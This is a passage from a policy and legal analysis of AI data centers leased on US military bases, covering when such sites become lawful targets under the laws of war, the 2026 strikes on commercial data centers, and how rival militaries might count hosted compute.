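| Standby contract | 2,500 to 25,000 accelerators, depending on the stage | Within a day, including secret work at a prepared site | The lessee only by breaching; the AI developer, if the contract does not bind it |

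In-kind rent delivers the fewest accelerators of any claim that provides chips, but it could make the other claims much faster to use. If the military took its 114 accelerators in a separate secure hall, the site would already have a classified connection, some cleared staff and officials who knew the building. The Air Force could then add accelerators from a rated order, a standby contract or a seizure to an approved system instead of setting up a new one.

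## When a commercial data center becomes a lawful target

Government claims on a data center could give the US military computing power in a war, but they could also give an enemy a reason to attack the site. Under the laws of war, an enemy may attack a data center only if it is a military objective. A site becomes one when the military uses it for the war, or when an attacker has reliable evidence that the military will. The government's legal power to take over the site is not enough, because the government has similar power over data centers all over the country. But even a small amount of military use can expose the whole building to lawful attack.

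### The definition of a military objective

The definition comes from Article 52(2) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States and Iran have not joined the protocol. However, according to *Military objectives*, an online guide from the NATO-accredited cyber defense center CCDCOE, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) regards the definition as customary law, which binds them anyway.

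An object is a military objective only if it meets two conditions. It must make an "effective contribution to military action" by its nature, location, purpose or use, and destroying, capturing or disabling it must offer a "definite military advantage" in the circumstances at the time. Anything else is a civilian object, and attacking it is unlawful.

| Ground | Meaning | At a data center |
|---|---|---|
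| Nature | The object is military in character, like a warship | Does not fit a commercial building |
| Location | Its position matters militarily, like a bridge on a supply route | Rarely applies, though some lawyers extend it to sites inside a secure military area |
| Use | It supports military action now | The accelerators are processing intelligence |
| Purpose | The enemy intends to use it for military action later | The military is about to move its targeting work there |

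Michael Schmitt, a specialist in the law of armed conflict, explains the other terms in Just Security's *When Civilian Infrastructure Becomes a Lawful Target* (2026). A contribution is "effective" if there is a real link, even an indirect one, between the object and the enemy's military action. "Military action" includes logistics, so running the military's supply software would count, as would choosing targets. A "definite" advantage is concrete rather than speculative. It must also be military, so hurting the enemy's economy or pushing its government toward negotiations does not qualify.

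An object's status can change during a war. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, a legal analysis of the March strikes, notes that a data center is not a target merely because someone once trained a military model there. If the government seized the example site for a two-month training run and then moved the model elsewhere, the site would become civilian again, unless the government was likely to return.

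An attacker also has to judge each building separately. *Wildberries and the Unit of Analysis in Targeting Law* (Davit Khachatryan, Lieber Institute, 2026) makes this point about Ukraine's strikes on more than twenty warehouses of the Russian online retailer Wildberries. A warehouse that supplies drone parts to the army does not make the company's other warehouses targets. Similarly, Amazon's cloud contract with the Pentagon does not make every Amazon data center a target. Under the prevailing view, an attacker in doubt must treat the building as civilian.

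### War-sustaining objects

The United States reads "effective contribution" more broadly than most countries do. The Pentagon's Law of War Manual counts contributions to an enemy's "war-fighting or war-sustaining capability". On this view, a military can sometimes attack an oil export terminal because the revenue pays for the war, even if none of the oil reaches the enemy's forces.

Most countries and commentators, including Schmitt, reject the view that a business becomes a lawful target because its revenue helps pay for a war. Nearly every productive business in a country at war does this, so the argument could make most of the economy a target. The military advantage is also uncertain, because lost revenue affects the fighting only indirectly, through markets, budgets and procurement decisions.

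Casey Biggerstaff, who teaches law at the US Military Academy, defends a narrower version of the American position in the Lieber Institute's *Ukraine’s Attacks on Oil Infrastructure and the “War-Sustaining” Debate* (2026). Under this version, an attacker would have to trace the money from a particular object to military operations. That might be possible for a major Russian oil port, since Ukraine's security chief says oil provides about 90% of Russia's defense budget.

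It is easy to trace the money from the example site, because at least half of any cash rent has to be available for the base that earned it. But the amount is tiny. Compared with the $1.15 trillion that the House voted to authorize for the Pentagon, a year's rent is:

$3 million ÷ $1.15 trillion ≈ 0.0003%

Destroying the site to stop this payment would offer no definite military advantage, even under the American view. A rival would have a better argument if weapons makers relied on the AI developer's model to produce missiles. The US manual lists power stations and oil refineries as examples of economic targets, and the United States would find it awkward to object if a rival added AI data centers to that list.

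### Whether a power to commandeer is enough

"Purpose" means intended future use. An attacker does not have to wait for enemy troops to move into a building, but it needs good reason to expect that they will. Schmitt's standard requires evidence reliable enough for a reasonable commander to conclude that the enemy will use the object, and "mere capacity for conversion" is not enough.

The sources differ on how certain the attacker has to be. The March analysis in Just Security requires near certainty. The Tallinn Manual 2.0, an expert study of how international law applies to cyber operations, uses the standard of what a reasonable attacker would conclude from the available information. A US Navy handbook is looser, suggesting that a civilian runway could qualify because the enemy "may" need it immediately after losing its military runways.

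The government's legal power to commandeer a data center does not by itself meet any of these tests. The government can also place rated orders with trucking companies and warehouses, so if that power were enough, an enemy could lawfully attack most of the US economy on the first day of a war. The power to revoke a lease is even weaker evidence, since using it would probably leave the military with an empty building.

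However, an attacker does not need proof of a formal decision. In the runway example, the loss of the other runways makes military use likely before anyone orders it. Suppose the attacker has already destroyed the Pentagon's own data centers, and only three commercial sites have secure halls and links to classified networks. A reasonable commander could well expect the military to move its work to those three.

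Lawyers disagree more about contracts. Moffet and Travers (2026), in *AWS in the Cross-Hairs*, suggest that a data center could be a target by purpose if its owner has an explicit contract to host military AI in the future. Just Security, addressing Amazon's general relationship with the Pentagon, focuses instead on the building's own service to the military. Each position seems right for the kind of contract it addresses. A contract to start targeting work at a named building next month is good evidence of future use, while a general cloud contract may not specify which building will do the work.

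A standby contract falls between these two, because the military may never call on it. The example site's retainer has an assumed 4% chance of a call-up each year, or about 0.3% in any given month, which is too low for a commander to conclude that the military will use the site. But a commander would be making this judgment during a war, when the contract's conditions for a call-up might already have been met many times over. In a war with China, the same contract would make military use of the site quite likely, especially if the military had already tested its software there.

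### Ships and airliners before and after a call-up

Whether a merchant ship or airliner is a lawful target also depends mainly on what it is doing. Under the San Remo Manual, a 1994 restatement of the law of naval warfare by legal and naval experts, an enemy merchant ship becomes a target if it carries troops, resupplies warships or sails under their escort, among other things. Belonging to a reserve fleet is not on the list. Civil airliners have stronger protection. An attacker normally has to try to divert a suspicious airliner for inspection and can shoot it down only as a last resort.

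The *Atlantic Conveyor* was an ordinary British container ship until the government requisitioned it in April 1982 for the Falklands War. It carried helicopters and fighter jets to the South Atlantic, where Argentine missiles hit it on 25 May. Argentina had no right to sink it while it was an idle commercial vessel that Britain might requisition, but the ship was plainly a lawful target once it was carrying military aircraft to the war.

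Peacetime plans matter more once a government starts to carry them out. In 1938 the British Admiralty issued instructions for merchant ships in wartime. After war broke out, it armed many of the ships and told them to report German submarines. The Nuremberg tribunal later declined to convict Admiral Karl Dönitz for his submarine attacks on Britain's armed merchant ships, citing how the Admiralty had used them.

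Physical preparation for military use can also weaken a ship's protection. A 1907 Hague convention protected enemy merchant ships from confiscation if they were in port when a war began, but excluded ships "whose build shows that they are intended for conversion into war-ships". The rule concerned capture rather than attack, but it suggests that a secure hall with classified cabling would weaken a data center's protection more than a signed contract would.

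The comparison is less reassuring for data centers. A navy can stop and search a merchant ship, but an attacker can't inspect a data center in enemy territory before striking it. It is also easy to see when a ship has been called up, whereas calling up accelerators may leave no visible trace. An attacker would therefore have to rely on contracts, public statements and intelligence, and might be too quick to treat a standby contract as proof that the accelerators had been called up.

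### Four versions of the example site

| Version | Is the data center a military objective? | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Purely commercial, on base land | No | Its position inside a base |
| 114 accelerators supplied as rent | Yes, if they support military action | Whether the attacker must spare the rest of the building |
| Signed but unused standby contract | Not because of the signature alone | How likely a call-up is in the current war |
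| Active rated order for 5,000 accelerators | Yes, if they support military action | What the military is running |

Government ownership of the land does not make a purely commercial data center military. Moffet and Travers think a data center could qualify as a lawful target by its location if it is enclosed in a secure military area, but their example is a facility placed there to support nearby forces. A site that only serves a commercial AI developer contributes nothing to the base. It could still be damaged when an enemy attacks the runway next door, and lawyers disagree about how an attacker should treat civilian buildings inside a base. The Air Force's plan to move the base fence would separate the site from the base more clearly.

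The 114 accelerators provided to the Army as rent fill two of the site's 700 racks. If they process intelligence, the entire building becomes a military objective under the majority view. Schmitt prefers a minority view, under which the rest of the building stays civilian if the attacker can identify and hit only the military part. Under either view, a separate civilian building next door stays protected. If the Army used its share only for the personnel records of civilian staff with no link to military operations, the building would probably remain civilian.

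Under a standby contract, the site is civilian when the lessee signs and probably still civilian when a distant war begins. Its status becomes doubtful once a war reaches the stage at which the military can call up the accelerators. A call-up order for this site would normally make it a military objective, even before the first military job runs.

Accepting a rated order for targeting work makes a data center a lawful target by purpose, meaning its intended use, and then by actual use once the work starts. The order's DO or DX rating does not affect the site's status under the laws of war. A rated order for weather forecasts to help flood victims, for example, would not support military action. The site should become civilian again when the order ends, but an enemy might not find out for months.

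The power plant could become a target before the accelerators do. As Schmitt notes, a power plant that supplies a command center contributes to military action even if nearly all of its electricity goes to civilians. The Army's demand for backup power is public, so an enemy that had damaged the grid could reasonably expect the plant to power the base. Destroying the plant would also shut down all 50,000 accelerators, so the enemy could stop the computing without showing that the data center was a military objective.

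### Civilian users and the duty to separate

Under the rule of proportionality, an attack on a military objective is still unlawful if the attacker expects civilian harm that would be excessive compared with the military advantage. The attacker must also take feasible precautions to reduce the harm, for example by choosing a different weapon or time.

Under the rated order, 45,000 of the site's accelerators would still be doing civilian work. At $30,000 each, they are worth:

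45,000 × $30,000 = $1.35 billion

According to Just Security, the United States and Israel would not count damage to these civilian accelerators separately, because they are part of a single building that has become a military objective. The ICRC would count it. The law sets no fixed ratio between civilian property and military advantage, but destroying $1.35 billion of civilian equipment would be harder to justify to stop 114 military accelerators than to stop 5,000, particularly if the military could move its work elsewhere within hours.

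Moffet and Travers go further, arguing that a strike on a mixed data center may be indiscriminate because a bomb cannot hit only the military servers. That would give data centers more protection than other dual-use buildings get, and most lawyers seem unlikely to accept it. The argument is stronger where a cyber operation could disable the military work and leave the rest alone. The duty to take precautions would then favor the cyber operation.

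Both sides of the building dispute agree that an attacker must count foreseeable injuries and deaths outside the site. Losing access to a chatbot or a banking app is an inconvenience and does not count by itself, but the failure of a medical service might. *Data centre warfare* (2026), from DIESL, a research group at Aalto University and Oxford, reports that outages after Ukraine's strikes on Russian data centers affected glucose monitors. An attacker would often struggle to foresee such effects, because cloud companies rarely disclose which services run in which building.

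The defender must also take feasible steps to protect civilians from attacks, including keeping military work apart from civilian work. Klonowska and Schmitt (2026), in *Data Centers at War*, point out that peacetime decisions about where to put data centers may determine the risk to civilians in a war. The federal leases bring commercial computing closer to military forces, which makes the defender's duty harder to meet.

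The Army could reduce the risk by putting its share in a separate building with its own power supply. Amazon already makes self-contained data center modules for the Pentagon, and two racks would fit easily in one. The military would lose some flexibility, because a standby contract works best when it lets the military use any accelerator in the building. The lessee could also agree not to host hospital systems in a building that the military might use.

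### The March 2026 strikes on Amazon

On 1 March 2026, a day after the United States and Israel attacked Iran, Iranian drones hit two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centers in the United Arab Emirates. Amazon said that both were "directly struck" and that a nearby drone strike had damaged a third site, in Bahrain, according to AFP's *Drones hit Amazon data centers, facility in Gulf amid US-Israel-Iran war* (2026). Lawyers could not tell whether Iran had aimed at the Bahrain site and missed, or had been attacking something else.

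The drones caused fires, structural damage and power failures, and firefighting did further damage. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* reports that two of the three availability zones in Amazon's UAE region went offline. Amazon builds these zones to fail independently, so customers can switch to another when one goes down. Banking, payment and delivery services failed across the region, and the UAE sites were still disrupted on 11 March. In September, AWS said it had been unable to restore access to computing and data at two of the three sites, according to ABC News' *Ukraine's strikes on Russian data centers disrupt key services* (2026).

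Iranian state television said the Revolutionary Guard had attacked the data centers "to identify the role of these centres" in supporting enemy military and intelligence activities. If that was the real reason, the attack was unlawful, because an attacker has to identify a military objective before striking it. *The Legal and Policy Fallout from Data Center Strikes* (Abuwasel, 2026) reports a stronger claim by the Guard, that the sites supported US military and intelligence networks. Iran does not appear to have published evidence for either version. A researcher at Georgia Tech suggests that Iran may instead have wanted to punish the UAE for its ties with the United States. Such punishment would not count as a military advantage.

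Lawyers reached different conclusions from the same limited facts. Moffet and Travers call the strikes likely war crimes, because no public evidence showed that the sites had a military use. The March analysis in Just Security finds that the strikes were unlawful if the sites had no current or almost certain future military use, but that nobody outside the two militaries can rule out such use. ICT4Peace's *Bombing Clouds* (2026) sees a serious case for treating a data center as a military objective if it materially supports intelligence or AI targeting. SMEX, a digital rights group based in Lebanon, says data centers should not be lawful targets, but also urges governments and operators to take precautions to keep data centers from becoming targets.

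The Pentagon generally requires cloud companies to keep its data in the United States or on its own premises. A commercial data center in Dubai meets neither condition, which is one reason to doubt Iran's claim. A data center at Fort Bliss would meet both, and the Army has said publicly that it will receive a share of the computing there. An enemy that attacked Fort Bliss would have much better evidence of military use than Iran had in March, but it would still need to know what the Army was running and in which building.

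Iran later widened its threats. A statement on 31 March named Microsoft, Google, Nvidia and other American companies as targets, according to NDTV's *Why Iran's Drone Strikes On Data Centres Signal A New War Frontier*. Naming a company does not establish that any particular building is a military objective. In July, Iran justified another claimed strike on Amazon in Bahrain by citing the US military's use of AI on Amazon's platform, according to The New York Sun's *Tech Companies Increasingly Targeted as Satellite Images Back Up Latest Claims*.

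Moffet and Travers report that US and Israeli forces also bombed at least two data centers in Tehran on 5 March, but they find too little information to judge whether the strikes were lawful.

By October, Russia and Ukraine were also attacking each other's data centers. Russia's defense ministry said it struck four Ukrainian sites to reduce communications and disrupt military logistics and troop control, according to Xinhua's *Russia raids Ukrainian data centers* (2026). These military reasons would be enough to make each building a lawful target if they were true of it. Ukraine then hit three data centers of the Russian technology company Yandex in four days. A Ukrainian drone maker quoted in Xinhua's *Ukraine says it struck Russian data center, military-linked facilities* (2026) put the design capacity of one of them, in the Kaluga region, at 63 megawatts, nearly two-thirds of the example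 site's.

Ukraine would need to show that each of the three Yandex sites it struck supported Russian military action. Kyiv described the strikes as retaliation, but retaliation does not make a building a military objective, and Additional Protocol I, which binds both countries, forbids reprisals against civilian objects. The Sasovo site housed two of the company's three supercomputers, but large computing capacity alone is not evidence of military use.

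## Whether rivals count hosted compute as military capacity

A military planner in Beijing has to estimate how much computing the US military could use in a war, and how soon. That estimate can include a civilian data center long before it becomes a lawful target. A careful rival would probably count the Army's promised share at Fort Bliss as military capacity and the rest of the site as a reserve, much like other American data centers. No public Chinese document confirms this.

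Whether a rival's planner counts the compute at a given site as military capacity depends on which government claim the planner has in mind. The example site could add zero to 50,000 accelerators to the planner's estimate.

| What the planner counts | Accelerators |
|---|---|
| Chips the military owns | 0 |
| Computing the military receives as rent | 114 |
| A rated order for a tenth of the site | 5,000 |
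| The second stage of a standby contract | 10,000 |
| Everything the government could seize | 50,000 |

### The argument for counting it

The case for counting these data centers has five premises:

1. The US government can direct their computing in a war.
2. It can do so soon enough to matter.
3. The computing would be militarily useful.
4. Rivals know this, and they plan around what the United States could do, whatever it says it intends.
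5. Federal land makes the government's claim stronger or easier to see.

Premises 1 to 4 apply to almost any large American data center. Only the fifth singles out the leased sites.

A rival has some legal grounds to doubt that the US government could take control of hosted compute in wartime. Title I of the Defense Production Act may lapse, some suppliers can refuse rated orders, and no seizure law clearly covers a data center. But a planner would be rash to rely on these gaps in a major war, because Congress could close them within weeks or months. Anthropic's refusal to drop its limits on military use is a better reason for doubt, though that dispute was about a model, and a lessee that sells accelerator-hours has much less room to refuse.

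Secret work at an unprepared site would probably take months to start, so a planner preparing for a two-week war could reasonably ignore the site. The delay matters much less in a war lasting a year. A sensible estimate would therefore give a separate figure for each month of the war.

At its peak, the war with Iran needed only about 4% of the example site's capacity, and the military could buy that much elsewhere. The site is also modest by commercial standards. In *The Compute Coalition*, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) call 100 megawatts large "but no longer frontier-training scale". CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) cautions more generally that even a country that built artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that matches people at most tasks, might fail to turn it into military power.

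China's military seems to value AI highly. Admiral Sam Paparo, who commands US forces in the Pacific, told senators in April that it uses AI's value for finding targets and judging an adversary's intentions as a reason to want it, according to The Washington Times (2026). The Chinese presumably expect the Americans to want AI for the same purposes. David Deptula, the retired general who warned of a computing shortfall, told Ma (2026) that the country with the best data infrastructure will have "a decisive advantage" in future wars.

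The larger planned sites would also look big next to China's own supply. China's industry ministry put the country's AI computing at 2,185 exaflops in the first half of 2026, up 177% in a year, according to 经济参考报's *企业深化产业布局 算力网有望拉动4万亿元投资* (2026), an article in a newspaper run by the state news agency Xinhua. An exaflop is a billion billion calculations per second. Suppose each accelerator at the example site manages 2 petaflops (0.002 exaflops), a little less than Nvidia's Blackwell chips at the precision commonly used for training:

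50,000 accelerators × 0.002 exaflops = 100 exaflops

That is less than 5% of the Chinese total. But 3 gigawatts at Fort Bliss would provide about 3,000 exaflops, more than the ministry counted in all of China. This comparison overstates the site's relative size, because the Army has not confirmed a signed lease there and China's total will be much higher by 2029. Still, a Chinese planner who believed the Army's April figures would find it hard to leave Fort Bliss out of an estimate of U.S. military capacity.

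### What Chinese sources say about the base deals

The fourth premise depends on what rivals think, and there is little evidence of that. No Chinese government statement, military publication or scholarly article on the US base data centers appears to be public. China's military may have assessed them in secret, or it may have paid them little attention so far because none of them is running.

The Chinese press has covered the deals as business news. The fullest account, 李's *以土地换算力* ("Trading Land for Compute") on the financial news site Wallstreetcn, draws on the Financial Times, covers water and power at length, and ends with a standard warning about investment risk. It also reports that the U.S. Army will receive computing for military data processing and wants campuses that combine commercial computing, sensitive military work and on-site power. Chinese planners can therefore learn about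 the arrangement from public sources. But the article was written for investors, so it is not evidence of how Beijing sees the sites.

A commentary about a different deal comes closer to the argument. In September the Pentagon was discussing a loan of about $5 billion to Fluidstack, an AI cloud company, to strengthen the American supply chain for data centers. 凤凰网's *美国国防部拟向AI云计算公司Fluidstack提供50亿美元贷款，强化本土数据中心供应链* (2026), on the Chinese news site Phoenix, concluded that data centers were clearly no longer just commercial infrastructure and now figured in national security calculations alongside chips, energy and minerals. It drew this conclusion from the proposed Pentagon loan and did not mention bases. If Chinese officials reason the same way, a data center could attract their attention wherever it is located.

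半月谈's *算力竞争* (2026) calls computing power a new focus of global competition. Xinhua runs the magazine for the Communist Party's propaganda department, so this is closer to an official view, but it concerns computing in general. The Taiwanese trade paper DIGITIMES's *國防資料中心成AI戰略資源 美國陸軍警告國會嚴控恐拖累擴建* (2026) used the term "military data centers" in reporting the U.S. Army's warning that new restrictions could slow their expansion. In Russia, ServerNews' *ЦОД с боеприпасами* (2026) ("A Data Center with Ammunition") covered the Army's nine-base offer as industry news, despite the headline.

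Iran is the clearest case of a rival government treating American commercial computing as military. It threatened eighteen technology companies after the March strikes, according to the Modern War Institute, a research center at West Point. Iran had reasons to punish American companies regardless of how their computers were used, so its statements are weak evidence of how a more careful planner would classify hosted compute.

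The way military planners generally work supports the fourth premise better than any of these sources does. American analysts, for example, often include China's civilian car ferries when they estimate how many troops it could land on Taiwan, without waiting for Beijing to announce that it would use them. They do give weight to the fact that the ferries have carried military vehicles in landing exercises and that China has adopted standards for building some civilian ships to suit military needs. A Chinese planner might likewise give more weight to a data center with a secure hall and a record of military tests.

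### Army and Air Force signals

Rated orders reach data centers anywhere in the country, so the fifth premise is the easiest to attack. The United States had almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters in May 2025, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues, before the military had offered any of the current leases. The Texas Tribune describes two other very large projects near Fort Bliss: Meta's data center and Project Jupiter, a $165 billion campus for Oracle and OpenAI across the state line in New Mexico. A planner who counted only the compute at Fort Bliss would badly underestimate the capacity the government could call on around El Paso.

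A rival that mainly fears an American breakthrough in AI would care even less about who owns the land. It would watch the sites large enough to train the most advanced models, and most of those are private.

Building on federal land makes the military's interest easier to see, particularly at the Army's sites. Driscoll called AI "a strategic asset" and the data centers "a critical resource" for the Army's strategy. The U.S. Army announcement also says the program will increase computing "for the warfighter" and quotes the commander of the Army Corps of Engineers on "engineering a strategic competitive advantage". According to Bisnow, Driscoll told reporters when explaining the program, "We just have massive demands".

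Some American defense writing already ties AI data centers to the military. CSIS's *The U.S. Army and a Second Manhattan Project for AI* recalls how the Army built and guarded the secret cities where scientists developed the atomic bomb, and suggests it could play a similar role in AI. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Data Centers at Risk* says that "compute is combat power" and that the boundary between civilian computing and military command "has effectively vanished". It argues that the government should defend the most important data centers as it defends strategic ports and air bases. Both papers are by outside analysts, but a Chinese analyst could cite them as evidence that Americans already count this computing as military.

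By contrast, Robert Moriarty, who is responsible for Air Force installations, said the centers would serve private companies outside military projects, according to the Association of Defense Communities' *Air Force Leasing Land for Private Data Centers* (2025). However, the Department of the Air Force says it chose the five bases partly for their "strategic importance". The phrase may mean only that the bases are well located, but a suspicious reader could take it as evidence of a military purpose.

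A rival should give more weight to the share of computing promised to the Army than to any of these statements, because a lease would give the Army a right to use that share every day. The Air Force's sites would give the military no computing by default, so a rival has little reason to rank them above a commercial data center of the same size on private land. Their power plants are a partial exception, because the Air Force wants the right of first refusal on their power during an outage.

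### How Washington counts Chinese computing

The United States already treats much of China's commercial technology as a potential military resource. It usually justifies this by citing military-civil fusion, a Chinese state policy of developing civilian and military technology together. American officials argue that the policy makes it hard to identify purely commercial customers in China.

Section 1260H of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2021 requires the Pentagon to list "Chinese military companies" that operate in the United States. A company can qualify because China's military owns or controls it, or because it is a "military-civil fusion contributor" to the Chinese defense industrial base. A company can count as a contributor if, for example, it has ties to China's industry ministry or is located in a military-civil fusion enterprise zone. In January 2025, the Pentagon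 added Tencent, which runs one of China's largest cloud businesses, to the list. Tencent denied being a military company.

A Chinese official who applied the same tests to the United States could easily list Carlyle and CyrusOne if they sign their leases, because both would operate on Army land and supply the Army with computing. An Air Force lessee would be harder to classify, because it would also be on military land but might do no military work. The American test requires a contribution to the defense industrial base as well, so location alone should not be enough.

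The courts have given the Pentagon considerable discretion under this law. In September 2025 a federal judge upheld the listing of the drone maker DJI, partly because its products had substantial military uses, even though DJI had a policy against military use. If China applied the same reasoning, it could list a company that leases an Air Force site if the military could readily use the company's chips, despite the Air Force's assurance that its sites "will primarily support commercial use."

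Export controls cover far more than the companies on the list. In October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted sales of advanced chips to China as a whole, citing the chips' value for weapons and military decision-making. It also restricted exports for any Chinese supercomputer, regardless of the user, that delivers at least 100 petaflops of high-precision computing within 41,600 cubic feet. About 1,500 Nvidia H100 chips could reach that threshold, and the example site has more than thirty times as many accelerators.

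Washington has not applied this logic consistently. In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip, a more capable version of the H100, to approved Chinese customers. Either his administration thought it could tell those customers apart from the military, or it accepted some risk of military use in return for the sales.

Some American claims about Chinese data centers also rest on little evidence. The Foreign Policy Research Institute article says that China plans more than 300 new data centers that "explicitly combine commercial and defense functions", but cites no source for the number. *草原上崛起算力之城* (刘, 安 and 王, 2026), a Xinhua feature that the Chinese military's news site reprinted, describes a computing hub in Hohhot, Inner Mongolia. The uses it describes are civilian, including phone assistants, games, financial trading and the training of self-driving cars.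 The reprint is much weaker evidence of military involvement than a share of computing written into a lease.

### What Beijing can requisition

China's National Defense Mobilization Law of 2010 covers data centers more clearly than any American seizure law. American lawyers would have to argue that a data center is a "factory" under a 1917 law. In China, after the state orders a mobilization, governments at county level and above may requisition civilian resources if reserve supplies cannot meet the need in time. The law defines these resources as facilities, equipment, premises and other materials that organizations or individuals own or use for production, services or daily life, so it covers a data center as a facility and its accelerators as equipment.

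Military units submit their needs to the local government, which requisitions the property and gives the owner a receipt. The government can have the property altered for military use. Afterward, it must restore the property to its original function, return it, and compensate the owner for direct economic losses under state rules. That probably excludes most lost profits, so a Chinese cloud company could recover much less than the $657 million a court might award the example site's lessee for six months. The law's exemptions include homes, schools and hospitals, but not data centers. The law also allows requisition during military exercises under separate rules, so the armed forces could practice requisitioning data centers in peacetime.

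Like the American laws, the Chinese law has conditions. Beijing has to order a mobilization before it can use the law for a war, although it has plenty of informal influence over companies in the meantime. Washington can issue rated orders without a new bill as long as Title I remains in force. The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, therefore exaggerates the difference when it claims that China could put its technology sector to work for its military "tomorrow", while the United States would have to pass a bill first.

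### Whether consistency obliges each side to count

If American planners count Tencent's data centers because Beijing could requisition them, they should expect Chinese planners to count Fort Bliss for the same reason. Both sides should use the same test, but it can give different results, because a Chinese company would find it very hard to refuse its government in public, while Anthropic refused the Pentagon and then sued it. American planners can fairly assume that Beijing would face less resistance from companies.

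This difference matters more for models than for accelerators. The two governments' powers over raw computing are closer than American officials tend to suggest, and the United States has a larger supply of advanced computing. A Chinese planner could assume that courts and reluctant companies would keep much of that supply from the American government, and still estimate more usable capacity than an American planner would for China.

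Counting a data center as military capacity also doesn't give anyone the right to attack it, though a recent dispute shows how easily the two questions are confused. Jacob Stokes, who wrote the CNAS report, said at an event in September that US agencies should work out what intelligence they would need to justify strikes on Chinese data centers that train or run AGI. The report's options reportedly include a preventive strike before China has AGI. Its published summary is milder and recommends an exercise on when and how the United States might intervene to stop China from developing AGI.

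中华网's *鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议“军事打击”中国数据中心* (2026), an article republished from the nationalist news site Guancha, called Chinese data centers civilian infrastructure. It approvingly quoted William Hartung, an American arms analyst, who said it would be extremely reckless to attack them over what they might do in the future. 看看新闻's *人工智能专家：妄言攻击中国数据中心因为美国急了* (2026), from a Shanghai broadcaster, carried a Chinese AI researcher's view that talk of attacking the centers came from American anxiety. Hartung's argument applies to Fort Bliss as well as Hohhot, but a Chinese official could accept it and still count Fort Bliss in an estimate of American strength.

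### How arms control has treated convertible civilian assets

Governments have faced this problem before with ships, aircraft and nuclear material, and have handled it in several ways.

| Agreement or rule | Treatment of civilian assets | Equivalent for data centers |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | Left merchant ships out of the limits, but banned most peacetime preparation for arming them | No secure halls or classified links in commercial sites |
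| Allied rules for German aviation, 1922–26 | Capped the speed, altitude and payload of civil aircraft | A cap on the computing at any one site |
| International nuclear safeguards | Track civilian material and inspect it more often if a state could quickly turn it into a weapon | More frequent inspection of sites that could quickly start military work |
| Iran nuclear deal, 2015 | Capped civilian enrichment to lengthen the time needed to make material for a bomb | A cap on the computing a military could use within a set time |

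The naval treaty's approach would suit data centers best, because a secure hall takes months to build and inspectors could see it. Performance caps look less promising, because German companies avoided the aviation rules by building aircraft abroad, and AI companies could move their chips even more easily.

Any cap would also need a sensible unit. The Hohhot feature describes a China Mobile center with about 20,000 accelerators and 6.7 exaflops. That is 40% as many chips as the example site but only about 7% of its computing, assuming the example site's chips deliver 2 petaflops each. A treaty that counted chips would therefore badly overstate the Chinese center's capacity, but a limit in exaflops would need updating with almost every generation of hardware.

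The nuclear comparison fails on verification. An inspector can weigh plutonium and measure how far a plant has enriched its uranium. An inspector at a data center can count the racks but cannot tell from outside whether the operator is using them to answer customers' questions or to choose targets, and the operator can switch between the two in minutes. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers from the University of Pennsylvania, finds traditional arms control poorly suited to AGI. One idea in it is an "AI cartel" that would distinguish military from civilian applications. Its members would still need a distinction that an operator could not undo overnight by changing software.

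### Which assurances a rival could believe

The United States could try to persuade rivals to count the leased sites as civilian. The Army could publish its leases, cap the military's share of the computing, or keep military computing at separate sites.

Rivals would find the terms of a published lease believable, including how much computing the Army receives and whether the Secretary kept the power to revoke the lease. But a lease does not limit rated orders, and a rival would suspect that there was also a secret contract. Publication would still help if Chinese officials think the military's share is larger than the Army has negotiated.

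A cap on the Army's use of a site would reassure a rival less than the percentage suggests. If the Army limited itself to 5% of the example site, it could still use 2,500 accelerators, more than the roughly 1,850 needed for the busiest day of AI use in the war with Iran. At a 3-gigawatt site at Fort Bliss, 5% would be 75,000 accelerators. A rival would also have no way to check that the Army was staying within the limit, and the Army could drop the limit on the first day of a war.

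Physical separation is the most credible of the three. Satellite images can show a moved fence, a separate building and its power lines, though not a buried fiber cable. If a commercial site also had no secure hall, classified connection or cleared staff, a rival would have some warning even if the government later broke its promise. The Air Force could offer this fairly easily, since it already wants to move its fences and says it does not currently plan to use the sites.

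The Army would have to give up more, because the preparations that make a standby contract fast, such as a tested secure hall, would also lead a rival to count the whole site as military capacity. The Army could limit the problem by preparing a few halls openly and leaving its other leased buildings commercial. China would have to offer something comparable, perhaps a commitment not to use commercial data centers in military exercises. Neither government appears to have proposed such an exchange, but they could raise it through the channel for AI talks that, according to CNAS, Trump and Xi told their representatives in May to set up.
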